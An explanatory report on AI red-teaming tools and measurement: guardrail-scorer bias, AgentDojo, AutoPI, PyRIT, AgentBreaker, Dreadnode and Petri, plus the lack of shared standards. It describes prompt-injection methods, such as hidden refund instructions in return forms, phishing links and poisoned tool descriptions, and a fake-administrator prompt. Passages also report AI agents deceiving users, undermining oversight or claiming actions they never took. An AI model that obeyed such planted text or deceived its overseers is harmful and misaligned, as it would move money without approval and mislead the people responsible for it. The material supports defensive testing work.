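If the same classifier is used both to block harmful answers and to count them, the count will normally miss any that got past the guardrail. The classifier has already labelled those answers safe, and it will normally give the same text the same label if its settings haven't changed.

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes 100 harmful answers in response to 1,000 attacks. The table compares a strong guardrail with a weak one, and assumes that a separate scorer finds 80% of the remaining harmful answers and raises no false alarms:

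| | Strong guardrail | Weak guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers blocked | 90 | 40 |
| Harmful answers that reach the attacker | 10 | 60 |
| True attack success rate | 1% | 6% |
| Rate measured by the guardrail's own classifier | 0% | 0% |
| Rate measured by the separate scorer | 0.8% | 4.8% |

The classifier gives a rate of 0% for both guardrails, although one lets through six times as many harmful answers as the other. The correction for scorer errors can't recover the true rate, because the classifier's true and false positive rates are both zero among the answers that get through. A before-and-after comparison with the strong classifier as scorer would also mislead, because the rate would appear to fall from 9% without the guardrail to 0% with it, while the true rate fell from 10% to 1%.

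An early benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons shows how many harmful answers a classifier can miss. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) used the original Llama Guard to score 560,170 answers from 13 models, and it flagged 4.8% as unsafe. People then checked 660 flagged and 660 unflagged answers, and judged 358 of the flagged and 88 of the unflagged ones unsafe. Weighting the two groups by their share of all the answers gives a true unsafe rate of about 15%, and Llama Guard caught about a sixth of those unsafe answers. This estimate is rough because the sample covered models and types of harm more evenly than the full set did. MLCommons considered the classifier accurate enough for that version, which seems generous. If a developer had used Llama Guard to filter a model's answers, the model could have earned a nearly perfect score while still giving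 the unsafe answers that the classifier missed.

MLCommons later guarded against this risk by keeping secret which models make up its version 1.0 scorer, as *AILuminate* (2025) describes. Otherwise, someone could install the scorer as a guardrail and get a perfect score. The secrecy also makes the scorer harder for outsiders to check. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) took the simpler approach of using the classifier WildGuard only as a guardrail and having a different model judge the answers. It checked that judge against 100 hand-labeled answers. Since different classifiers often make the same mistakes, people should also read some of the answers that both the guardrail and the judge accepted.

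### From a real conversation to a lasting test

The conversation about order 5512 can show how monitoring and testing fit together. The guardrail lets the answer through because its list has no privacy category. At the end of the week, a scanner checks 20,000 conversations for personal details about anyone other than the customer and flags 40. A staff member confirms eight, and the traces show that five of them came from the same fault in the lookup tool.

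The red team now has a test case that nobody had thought to write, but it can't simply copy the conversation. *AILuminate* reports that MLCommons decided against using real users' prompts in its benchmark partly because of privacy. The team instead creates test accounts with invented addresses and writes 50 versions of the request, each about a neighbor, relative or colleague. It sends each version ten times to the complete system, including the guardrail. It scores the answers with an exact match on the invented addresses and with the scanner, since AISI lets Inspect users run Scout scanners as scorers. The chatbot reveals an address in 150 of the 500 conversations.

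The developers change the tool so that it returns an order only to the customer who placed it, and the shop adds a privacy category to the guardrail. In a second run, none of the 500 conversations reveals an address. The 95% Wilson interval for the rate still extends to about 0.8%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the same 50 requests are reused. The team also checks that customers can still track their own parcels, because a broken lookup tool would also pass the privacy test.

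The shop then runs the 50 requests before every release. If the results change, Transluce's *Docent Agent* can compare the two versions and cite the transcripts behind its explanation. In an example on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on a set of command-line tasks. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of tasks, compared with 29% for the older one, and Transluce attributed the drop to these time-outs. Time-outs could also make the shop's chatbot look safer, because a conversation that ends before the lookup reveals nothing.

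Meanwhile, the scanner keeps checking live conversations. If it still finds revealed addresses, the 50 requests did not cover every way to elicit them, and the cycle starts again. Failures that the scanner misses never become test cases, so Dubois and colleagues recommend also reviewing transcripts that a scanner did not flag.

### Whether monitoring counts as red teaming

Some companies use "red teaming" for the whole cycle of attacking, guarding and monitoring a system. Red Hat defines it as a deliberate attempt to break or exploit a target, but its red-teaming workflow also includes NeMo Guardrails and continuous monitoring. Directories of tools tend to separate these activities more clearly. Agent Security Index lists 17 guardrails, 16 tools for red teaming and evaluation, and 13 for audit and tracing, in separate categories. Yee includes NeMo Guardrails in CSET's catalogue but classes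 it as an assistive tool, not an evaluation tool.

The narrower usage is better because recording or blocking a stranger's attack is different from attacking the system with permission. Searching old transcripts for failures is closer to red teaming, but it becomes part of it only when testers use what they find to plan or score an attack. The distinction matters to the shop because, if it installs a guardrail but no tester attacks the chatbot, a month without alarms could mean either that there were no attacks or that the guardrail missed them all.

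## Tools for testing AI agents, 2024–2026

Suppose the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, send email and read customers' return forms. The chatbot is now an agent, and an attacker can do harm without talking to it. A customer could hide an instruction to issue a refund in a return form. When an employee later asks the agent to summarize the day's returns, it reads the form and, if it follows the instruction, pays a refund that nobody approved.

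An agent's written answer is poor evidence of what it did. The agent might write a perfect summary after paying an attacker, or claim to have sent a refund without calling the refund tool. A scorer that reads only the answer would get both cases wrong. *Agent-Fence* (2026) makes this objection to most existing safety tests, which judge a single response and so miss an agent that misuses its tools, corrupts its own memory or runs up costs over many steps.

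The tester therefore has to check the refund records, using a safe copy of the shop's systems with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. The tester must reset the copy to the same starting state before every run, or a refund left over from one attack could count as a success for the next. Testing on live systems is dangerous. When two NVIDIA researchers first ran an automated attacker against an agent with command-line access, the attacker tried to delete the file system and eventually crashed the agent. The researchers then restricted the attacker to harmless demonstrations.

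### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated environments for four kinds of agent: an office assistant ("Workspace"), a user of the messaging service Slack, a travel agent and a banking assistant. Each environment is an ordinary program that stores data such as emails or account balances and offers tools to read and change them. A test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one Slack test, the user asks for a summary of an article to go to a colleague called Alice, and the attacker wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link. The test then runs as follows:

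1. AgentDojo loads the starting data and plants the attacker's text where the agent will come across it, here on the article's web page.
2. The agent works on the user's task by calling tools, some of which change the stored data.
3. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, which shows what the agent has to read and therefore where to plant instructions. Some earlier benchmarks had a language model simulate the tools and judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because a planted instruction that fools the agent might also fool the simulator or the judge.

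AgentDojo measures how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The task completion figures are necessary because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. A weak agent can also look safe. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

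The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 tests. The current version has 949 because the Workspace environment grew from 240 tests to 560, which raised its share of the total from 38% to 59%. Workspace is also the hardest environment to attack, so the overall attack success rate against an agent would be lower on the current version than on the 2024 version even if the agent had not improved.

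### Where AgentDojo's scores stand now

AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack, a message that presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must do first. Current models mostly resist it. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, compared it with attackers that rewrite the planted text after each failure. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill uses an attacker model trained by trial and error. AutoPI has a language model write one attack for each of 132 variants in a catalogue of injection techniques and then rework the failures, or else rework only the fixed attack. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each attacker succeeded at least once:

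| Attacker | Most attempts per test on Qwen | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 1 | 10.4 | 4.1 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1 | 5.2 |
| AutoPI, whole catalogue | 529 | 42.9 | 6.2 |
| AutoPI, fixed attack reworked | 601 | 68.2 | 6.2 |

Extra attempts explain only part of the gap on Qwen, because Climbing the Hill succeeded in 42.6% of tests on its first attempt, four times the rate of the fixed attack. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have badly underestimated how vulnerable Qwen is.

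The figures for Claude Haiku 5.5 come from only 97 tests. The fixed attack succeeded in four of them (95% Wilson interval about 2% to 10%) and AutoPI in six (about 3% to 13%). Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate on this model is 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but that is a difference of one or two successes, too few to rank the attackers. The model resisted hundreds of attempts in most tests, which is better evidence of robustness than the fixed attack's low success rate.

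The threat model assumes the attacker knows what the user has asked for and learns after each attempt whether it worked. Someone hiding text in a return form would rarely have either piece of information. The 84.1% therefore measures what a well-informed attacker could find, and is weak evidence of how often real attacks succeed.

A high success rate can also come from repeating a few tricks. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks on Qwen claimed authority, and they covered 21 of the catalogue's 34 techniques. AutoPI's full run succeeded in half as many tests but covered 31 techniques. A developer who trains a model on successful attacks may need that variety, because the model could otherwise learn to resist only one kind of attack. AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because the catalogue used for scoring also guides its attacks. When the researchers compared equal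 numbers of successes, its lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4.

Developers also run AgentDojo in different ways. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model for personal devices, describes a version in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrites each attack up to six times. An "AgentDojo score" may therefore come from a test that allows the attacker one, six or 601 attempts, and it means little unless the developer also names the attacker and the limit on attempts.

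A defense can block a fixed attack completely and still miss adaptive attacks or stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which adds an adaptive attacker to AgentDojo, tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with and without PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions. The filter reduced the fixed attack's success rate from under 10% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adaptive attacker still succeeded in 8.2% of tests with the filter on.

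### What PyRIT can and cannot test

Few companies have a simulated copy of their own agent, and many already use tools made for chatbots. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, examined how well PyRIT covers the threats in its guide to red-teaming agents:

| Test | PyRIT's support |
|---|---|
| Long adversarial conversations | Full |
| Persuading the agent that it has a more privileged role | Yes, with custom prompts |
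| Gradually changing the agent's goal | Yes |
| Planting false memories | Yes, but judged only from the agent's replies |
| Misuse of tools | Partial; PyRIT cannot observe the tool calls |
| Changes in behavior over long tasks | Partial; the tester has to look for them |
| The agent's internal state | None |
| Several agents working together | None |

PyRIT's main limitation is that it scores only what the agent writes. One of the Alliance's sample tests sends the model a prompt saying that it is now an administrator and checks whether it refuses privileged requests. This test would record a failure if the shop's agent answered "Refund approved", whether or not any money moved, and a pass if the agent refused in words after calling the refund tool.

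The Alliance rates PyRIT's support at 80% for testing how agents respond to prompts and 40% for checking what they do. These figures look more like summary judgments than measurements, and the listed test setup used GPT-4 through an API, not a working agent with tools. PyRIT 1.0.0 came out a month after the evaluation, so some details may have changed.

A team can fill much of the gap itself. PyRIT could submit the shop's return form through a browser, a tracing tool could record the tool calls, and a short program could compare the refund records before and after the attack. The shop would have to write the code that connects these tools, and PyRIT would supply only the attack and the conversation log.

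Testers can also test an agent's steps separately. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes Agent Red Teaming via Probes, a method that inserts hostile content at a chosen point in an agent's workflow and measures its effects at later points. In the bank's document-search assistant, a tester could put the complaint letter directly among the search results and measure how the model and the filter handle it. The search would still need its own test because this method bypasses it.

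### AgentBreaker

NVIDIA researchers Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen presented AgentBreaker, an open-source scanner for agents, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. SC Media (2026) describes a loop with four stages:

1. The scanner maps the agent's purpose, its tools and what each tool can do, mostly by asking the agent.
2. It looks for possible weaknesses in those tools.
3. It tries to exploit one.
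4. If the attempt fails, it changes the attack and tries again.

Lanyado advised asking the agent about its tools several times, each time in a new conversation, because a model that detects a possible attack may leave some out. This first stage is the main difference from garak, whose stored probes are the same whether an agent can issue refunds or only search a catalogue.

The researchers used two measures. The exploit success rate is the share of vulnerable tools that the scanner managed to exploit. The attack success rate is the share of the scanner's attack messages that worked, whereas in most other tests it counts goals. If six of the scanner's 40 messages work and together exploit three of an agent's five vulnerable tools, the exploit success rate is 3/5, or 60%, and the attack success rate is 6/40, or 15%. Calculating the exploit success rate requires a list of the vulnerable tools,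 which researchers have for agents they built themselves but a company scanning its own agent does not.

The attacks come from a language model, and the choice of model affects both rates:

| Attacker model | Exploit success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.2% | 16.1% |
| AgentBreaker's fine-tuned Nemotron | 66.1% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4% | 14% |
| Open models without fine-tuning | about 40% to 53% | 6.3% to 10% |

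To fine-tune Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model from NVIDIA, the researchers needed records of attacks on thousands of agents. Building that many agents would have taken too long, so they had language models play them. As Cohen put it, the attacker "doesn't care if the agent is a real one or not." They started with 500 profiles, expanded them to 4,500 mock agents by varying reply style and security level, and kept the 1,000 that differed most. Attacks on these produced about 5,000 training examples.

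Mock agents are suitable for training, where the attacker can learn from a plausible reply, but they would be a poor way to measure success because a mock agent can write that it has deleted a file when no file exists. AgentDojo avoids simulators for this reason. Lanyado and Cohen had a related problem with their judge, which at one point accepted a program that only printed "hello world" as a successful exploit. They had to change the judge to check the effect of an attack instead of the agent's compliance.

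The first round of fine-tuning raised Nemotron's exploit success rate from 52.4% to 59.6%. The rate later rose to 66.1% after the switch to cleaner training data and changes to the loop, including the use of several attacker models and other models that recommend what to try after a failure. It is unclear how much of the later rise came from the fine-tuning. The tests covered 30 agents, so the 2-point gap to Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be chance.

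Cost is the stronger argument for the small model. A scan cost about $0.007, compared with about $0.69 for a frontier model, and the researchers estimate that the small model is 75 to 125 times cheaper overall. The research firm Gartner expects a very large company to have 150,000 agents by 2028, and scanning each one once would cost about $1,000 instead of $100,000. A self-hosted model also refuses less often and keeps details of the agents inside the company. It doesn't reduce the cost of having people check the findings and repair the tools, and cheaper scans may give them more work.

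### Dreadnode's red-teaming agent

AgentBreaker is built to attack agents, while Dreadnode's product is itself an agent that runs tests from a plain-language objective. Dheekonda and colleagues described the product in May 2026. It can draw on more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of rewriting a prompt and 130 scorers. It turns the objective into a Python script, sorts the results by severity and links them to published risk lists. The tester can then ask for changes, such as another attack method on the same target. The script is saved, so a second tester can inspect and rerun it.

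In the company's case study, the agent tested Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, on 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It used three attack methods, including TAP and Crescendo, with four ways of rewriting the prompts as well as none. The run took about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%, but their detailed results support a lower figure:

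| Result | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |
| Counted as a finding | 573 | 85.0% |

The 85% success rate matches the number of findings, meaning answers that scored at least 0.3 out of 1 for harmfulness. Only 421 answers were full or partial jailbreaks, so the other 152 findings must be answers classed as refusals in the same results. The paper also lists exactly 152 low-severity findings. Without those 152, the success rate is 62.5%.

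Even that figure depends on a single language model, Kimi K2, which both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. The target was a chat model with no tools, so the case study is not evidence about attacks on agents, although Dreadnode's catalogue includes such attacks. The study also has no comparison group. Supporting the title's claim that the work shrinks "from weeks to hours" would require a skilled tester to attack the same model with older tools, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The case study does show that the software can complete a large run from a plain-language request. Someone other than the vendor still needs to test how well it chooses attacks for other targets.

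### Petri and auditing agents

The tools described so far test agents against an attacker who wants something from them. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests whether an agent deceives its user or hides a mistake even when nobody is attacking it. It uses three language models. The auditor receives a short description of a situation and acts it out over many turns, playing the user and inventing the results of tool calls. The target responds as it would in normal use. The judge then scores the whole transcript for problems such as deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests.

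For the shop's agent, the description might be "a manager wants this month's complaints to look better." The auditor would play the manager, supply fake complaint records and see whether the agent alters them. It could press harder if the agent refuses, or return to the subject 20 turns later, which a list of stored prompts can't do.

Petri's first published run tested 14 models with 111 starting descriptions and drew out deception, attempts to undermine human oversight and cooperation with misuse. These are useful examples of what the models can do, but the auditor steers each conversation toward such behavior, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. A language model also judged the transcripts, so people need to read them before relying on its verdicts.

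Because the auditor generates the target's surroundings, the target may detect that they are artificial and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make scenarios more realistic. Version 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which can run the target with the same instructions and surrounding software as in a real product. This makes Petri more useful for testing a particular agent, since a model may behave differently with those instructions.

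Anthropic has used Petri to assess each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that also works on Inspect and Scout, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. This removes one conflict of interest, but users still choose the models that act as auditor and judge, and both may come from a company whose products the users are testing.

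### Dependence on the model and on its surroundings

Like PAIR, most of these tools can run against a new model with little or no new code. Gradient methods such as GCG need much more. To run GCG in AgentDojo for *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had to add access to the models' gradients and handle each model family's prompt format. They also set GCG's target to a sentence agreeing to the attacker's request, because an exact tool call is long and easy to get slightly wrong. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attacks, while TAP, which needs only text replies, succeeded in 45.2%.

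The success of an attack still depends on the model it targets. Hofer and colleagues found that planted text optimized over several tasks also worked on new tasks and in other applications. Text optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and even TAP attacks aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded only about 5% of the time.

Results also depend on the agent's environment. AgentDojo's fixed attack worked on Qwen3.6-35B in 10.4% of tests. When Damianakis and Psounis tried it on the same model in IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios with different tools, it never worked. IPI Arena defines success more strictly, often requiring the agent to hide the harmful action from the user, so the environment may not account for the whole difference.

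In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models in AgentDojo and put the same hostile text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. The attack's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash was 8.8% through the output and 74.6% through the description, while on GPT-4.1 it was 54.9% and 6.8%. Between the two tests, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) changed order. Two unrelated rankings would reverse about half the pairs, so a model's rank on one test barely predicted its rank on the other.

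Large changes were concentrated in a few models. For the median model, testing only the tool's output underestimated the higher of the two success rates by 1.4 percentage points. A tool's description matters only if an attacker can change it, which is plausible for a tool from an outside supplier but less so for one the shop wrote itself.

The user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. In banking tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the agent to work out what to do, and 13.9% of the time when it spelled out the action. "Deal with today's returns" is therefore probably a riskier instruction for the shop's agent than "refund order 5512".

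Agent-testing tools have made it easier to adapt tests to a new model, but testers now also have to reproduce the agent's environment. AutoPI needed only a small connecting program for IPI Arena because others had already built the scenarios and checks. Nobody has done this for the shop's refund system. AgentBreaker can discover the shop's tools by itself, but the shop has to provide a safe copy of them and decide which refunds count as unauthorized. It also has to repeat the tests when it adds a tool or rewrites a tool's description, even if the model stays the same.

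Sakib and colleagues used results from three of AgentDojo's four environments to predict whether, in the fourth, each model would be more vulnerable to injected text in a tool's output or in the tool's description. The predictions were right in 40 of 52 cases, which is good enough to decide which attack to test first, but not to skip testing the other.

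## Why there is no standard set of tools, 2023–2026

As the shop's agent shows, a thorough test can take several programs, and the tester has to write some of the code that connects them. A standard stack would remove most of that work. It would have five parts:

| Part | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| A common connection to targets | Any tool could attack any model, application or agent without new code |
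| A shared attack format | A tester could write an attack once and run it in every tool |
| A shared log format | One team could reread and rescore another team's results |
| Tested scorers | Users would know how often a scorer is wrong, and on which kinds of answer |
| Agreed severity ratings | "High" would mean the same thing in two different reports |

AI red teaming has much of the first part and only fragments of the others.

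### The comparison with conventional security testing

Conventional security has no single toolset either. Testers share some well-known programs, such as Nmap for mapping networks, but choose among many others. Practitioners mostly share names, scores and formats. A newly published flaw normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which ties it to particular versions of a product, so a scanner, the product's maker and a journalist can all refer to the same flaw. Many flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under a common scoring system.

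CVE numbers work well because anyone with the affected version can reproduce most software flaws, and an update removes them. Jailbreaks are harder to define precisely. SC World's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* points out that conventional tests assume the same input will produce the same output, whereas a language model may answer one prompt in several ways. A tester can still report how often an attack works, so the article overstates the problem when it concludes that standard methods cannot produce reproducible attacks. For agents, OWASP asks for both the steps to reproduce a failure and the observed rate.

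That rate applies to one version of one model with one set of instructions, and attacks often fail to transfer to other models. A numbered entry for a jailbreak would therefore need a long table of rates for different models, which someone would have to keep up to date. AVID, the public archive that accepts garak's results, is the closest equivalent to a CVE list. But a record that a model passed 215 of 256 attempts describes a test result rather than a flaw that an update can remove.

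### CSET's survey and catalogue

CSET surveyed 23 resources, 18 of which could test a target directly. Ready-made tests such as garak go out of date unless someone keeps adding new attacks, and CSET found that many of the tools had no active developer.

More than half of the 18 tools had AI scorers and none explicitly supported human scoring, but CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores were. The interfaces limited who could use each tool, since teams without programmers had to accept the threat model the developers had built in. Outputs ranged from complete logs to a single success rate, which is easy to compare but impossible to check without the log.

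The accompanying catalogue, which Yee last updated on August 25, 2025, has 24 entries. It too has 18 evaluation tools, but six assistive ones, one more than in the survey. Grouped by main purpose, the entries are very mixed:

| Main purpose | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking language models and agents | 9 | AgentDojo, aiapwn, FuzzyAI, garak, Giskard, HouYi, Promptfoo, promptmap, PyRIT |
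| Attacking classifiers and other conventional models | 2 | ART, CleverHans |
| Running tests of any kind | 3 | AnyCoder, Inspect, Project Moonshot |
| Explaining a model's outputs (interpretability) | 3 | AI Explainability 360, Captum, Learning Interpretability Tool |
| Measuring and reducing unfairness | 1 | AI Fairness 360 |
| Guarding a deployed system | 1 | NeMo Guardrails |
| Helping people write prompts | 5 | LLMBUS, Parseltongue, The Big Prompt Library, TokenBuster, ZetaLib |

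Grouping different kinds of tools together makes the field look more fragmented than it is. Captum estimates which parts of an input influenced the output, and Parseltongue converts text between encodings, so they don't compete with each other or with garak. No single interface would suit all three. Yee classes only ten of the 24 entries as red-teaming tools, and the lack of a standard matters most for those ten.

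Of the 18 evaluation tools, 17 are available as Python libraries and 13 can connect to a model through an API, but their outputs vary much more. Yee's entries describe three kinds of log for garak, a table and a Python object for FuzzyAI, and a report for Project Moonshot's benchmarks. A team that used all three would have to convert the results before it could count the failures.

### Different threat models

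The most common explanation for this variety is that testers worry about different things. Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 AI red-teaming practitioners for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a CSET study presented at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2026. They found that an exercise depends mainly on its threat model and the organization running it.

Tools also differ because each has a threat model built in, as CSET's survey concluded. In a 2024 review, OWASP checked ten open-source tools against 15 threats. All ten could test whether altered inputs mislead a model, but only ART could test whether an attacker can copy a model through its answers, and only Promptfoo could test indirect prompt injection. Nine of the 15 threats had no tool. Some of those gaps are reasonable. Theft of a model from a company's servers, for example, is a matter for conventional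 security testing. Other gaps have narrowed since then, and garak now has a probe for indirect prompt injection.

Different threat models are a good explanation for differences in attacks and scorers, but not for differences in how test records are stored. A bank that wants to protect board papers and a shop that wants to prevent false refunds can't use the same rule for success, but both tests record what the tester sent, what the system did and what the scorer decided. Conventional security testers also have varied threat models, yet they share CVE numbers.

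### Changing targets and uneven maintenance

Since 2023, the typical target has changed from a chat model to an application with document search, and then to an agent. Tool support has lagged behind. In August 2025, only seven of Yee's 18 evaluation tools supported multi-turn conversations, and only three listed tool use among their targets. garak was not among the seven, but its developers have since added a multi-turn attack.

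A standard log format from 2023 would probably have had one field for the prompt and one for the answer, with no place to record a refund that an agent issued without mentioning it. Developers therefore had some reason to delay standardizing logs. They had less reason to delay a standard for connecting tools to models, because the APIs of chat models have stayed similar enough for most tools to support several APIs.

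Poor maintenance may explain why small projects don't become standards. Owotogbe and colleagues found that only five of 28 robustness tools were active in January 2026, and OWASP recorded no updates after August 2024 to Prompt Fuzzer, a tool for testing a chatbot's instructions. A company would be unwise to build its testing around a project that may stop working with current software. But poor maintenance can't explain why garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo, Giskard and Inspect don't share a log format, because all five have active developers.

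### Unequal access and secrecy

Limited access to the target rules out many tools. Yee thinks only about four of Captum's 16 methods work on language models behind an API. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws, and that results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds of attack they run.

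In an OWASP example, a tester attacks a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips attacks that need the model's weights, because an attacker is very unlikely to steal them. Attacks that use only the model's outputs find nothing both practical and harmful. The tester then trains a copy of the model on a database of horse photographs and attacks the copy with PGD. Some of the altered images also work against the original, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the model fails the test. A tester whose tool supported only output-based attacks would have passed the model.

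Gradient-based tools remain separate from the rest because they need access to a model's gradients. Most scanners and frameworks for language models need only to send text and read the reply, so access explains little about the differences among them.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to sharing attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 about manual testing and 190 about automated testing. Some included the full instructions given to the human testers or attacker models. Others left them out to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red teaming without describing any instructions.

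Participants in a CSET workshop in December 2024 wanted more openness from companies. CSET accepts that companies have reasons for keeping their methods private, including proprietary data and the risk of helping attackers, but notes that public disclosure is essential to software security. But a software company can publish the details of a flaw once it has released an update, while many AI flaws have no complete fix, so a published jailbreak may keep working. A shared attack format would help a company move attacks between its own tools, but it would not make companies exchange attacks with each other.

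### No accepted measure

Success rates from different tools are usually not comparable, which makes it hard to agree on a standard test. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model as three choices:

M = (s, D, C)

Here s is the rule for what counts as a success, D is the distribution of attack goals, and C is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's access. Changing any of the three can change the rate.

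The shop's first test shows how D changes the overall success rate even when the chatbot, the attack and the scorer stay the same. The attack succeeded on 22% of requests for improper discounts or refunds and 2% of requests for personal details. The tester used equal numbers of each, so the overall rate was 12%. If the shop expects 90% of attackers to want discounts or refunds, the rate is 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 2% = 20%. If it expects only 10% to want them, the rate is 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2% = 4%.

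A standard could fix all three choices. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, came close by testing 18 attack methods on 33 models with consistent success criteria, according to Shen and colleagues. It is useful for comparing attacks, but its goals may have little to do with a shop's refunds. People could also apply a precise rule consistently and still measure nothing of interest. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

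The CSET workshop report suggests comparing jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. This suggestion has a similar weakness, because edit distance is easy to standardize but a poor guide to how much the meaning of a request has changed. The report also makes a better suggestion, that a test of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version so that readers can see what difference the guardrails make.

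The lack of a common measure therefore results mostly from differences in threat models. Scorer reliability is the exception, because developers could measure and publish their scorers' error rates on a few kinds of answer whatever threat model their users have. CSET's survey found that they had not done so.

### Commercial interests

Vendors have an interest in looking different from each other. HackerOne, which sells security testing, has its own weakness taxonomy alongside OWASP's categories, according to its *Advancing AI Red Teaming*. Dreadnode has its own severity scale. Promptfoo's main code was open source when OWASP reviewed it, but its red-teaming directory had a commercial license.

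The products may differ less than their marketing suggests. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that an OWASP guide for buyers warns about vendors that present stock jailbreak libraries as original work. Microsoft and NVIDIA give away their main tools, PyRIT and garak, and PyRIT's developers have added techniques from garak. None of this shows that a vendor has blocked a common format. Commercial interests probably affect labels, severity scales and reports more than they affect the attacks.

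Different threat models are the best-supported of the proposed causes, and they account for most of the variety in attacks and scorers. None of the causes is a good reason for incompatible logs. The logs are most likely incompatible because each team designed its records for its own tool and nobody has yet had enough reason to coordinate.

### Inconsistent reports

Reports on red teaming are as inconsistent as the logs. The practitioners whom Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed agreed that a report should include the threat model, details of the method, the harms that the testers elicited, and information that developers can use to fix them. The sample log line from the shop's first test records the attack, the chatbot's version and the temperature, and marks the attempt as a success. It omits the threat model, in which the attacker was a customer with access only to the chat window, and any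 suggestion of what the developers should change.

Oguine, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2026) see a similar gap in research on red-teaming datasets. Most earlier work had focused on benchmarks and success rates and paid little attention to how people define and create the datasets, so the team interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate them.

Results are also hard to track over time. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites an earlier analysis that found most such frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event. Because a model's answers vary, testers need to combine results from several runs. If garak finds three failures in the shop's chatbot on Monday and five on Tuesday, the difference may be chance, and a tool that stores the two runs separately won't help the shop determine whether it is.

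Teams can write better reports without using the same software. Two teams with different tools could both cover the practitioners' four points, and a reader could then at least see why their results differ.

### Shared lists, guides and formal standards

Standardization has gone furthest in naming risks and attacks. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, which CSET describes as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques against AI systems. OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. NIST has published a taxonomy of attacks and a general framework for managing AI risk, with a companion document on generative AI. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) explains that red teams use such taxonomies to organize their attacks and findings, although the practice still lacks a coherent theoretical foundation.

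Guides to red-teaming procedure are newer. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on October 20, divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The European standards body ETSI has published a standard, EN 304 223, but it covers AI systems rather than red teams. It sets 13 principles for securing those systems from design to retirement, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026).

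The first international standard specifically about AI red teaming is unfinished. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) registered the joint project, TS 42119-7, on April 15, 2025. It will cover terms, risks, methods, and ways of documenting and reporting findings. The project's stage code was 20.00, which means that it had only entered the work program. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026. There was no sign of a published version by early December. ISO/IEC (2025) has published another part of the same series, a general overview of AI testing.

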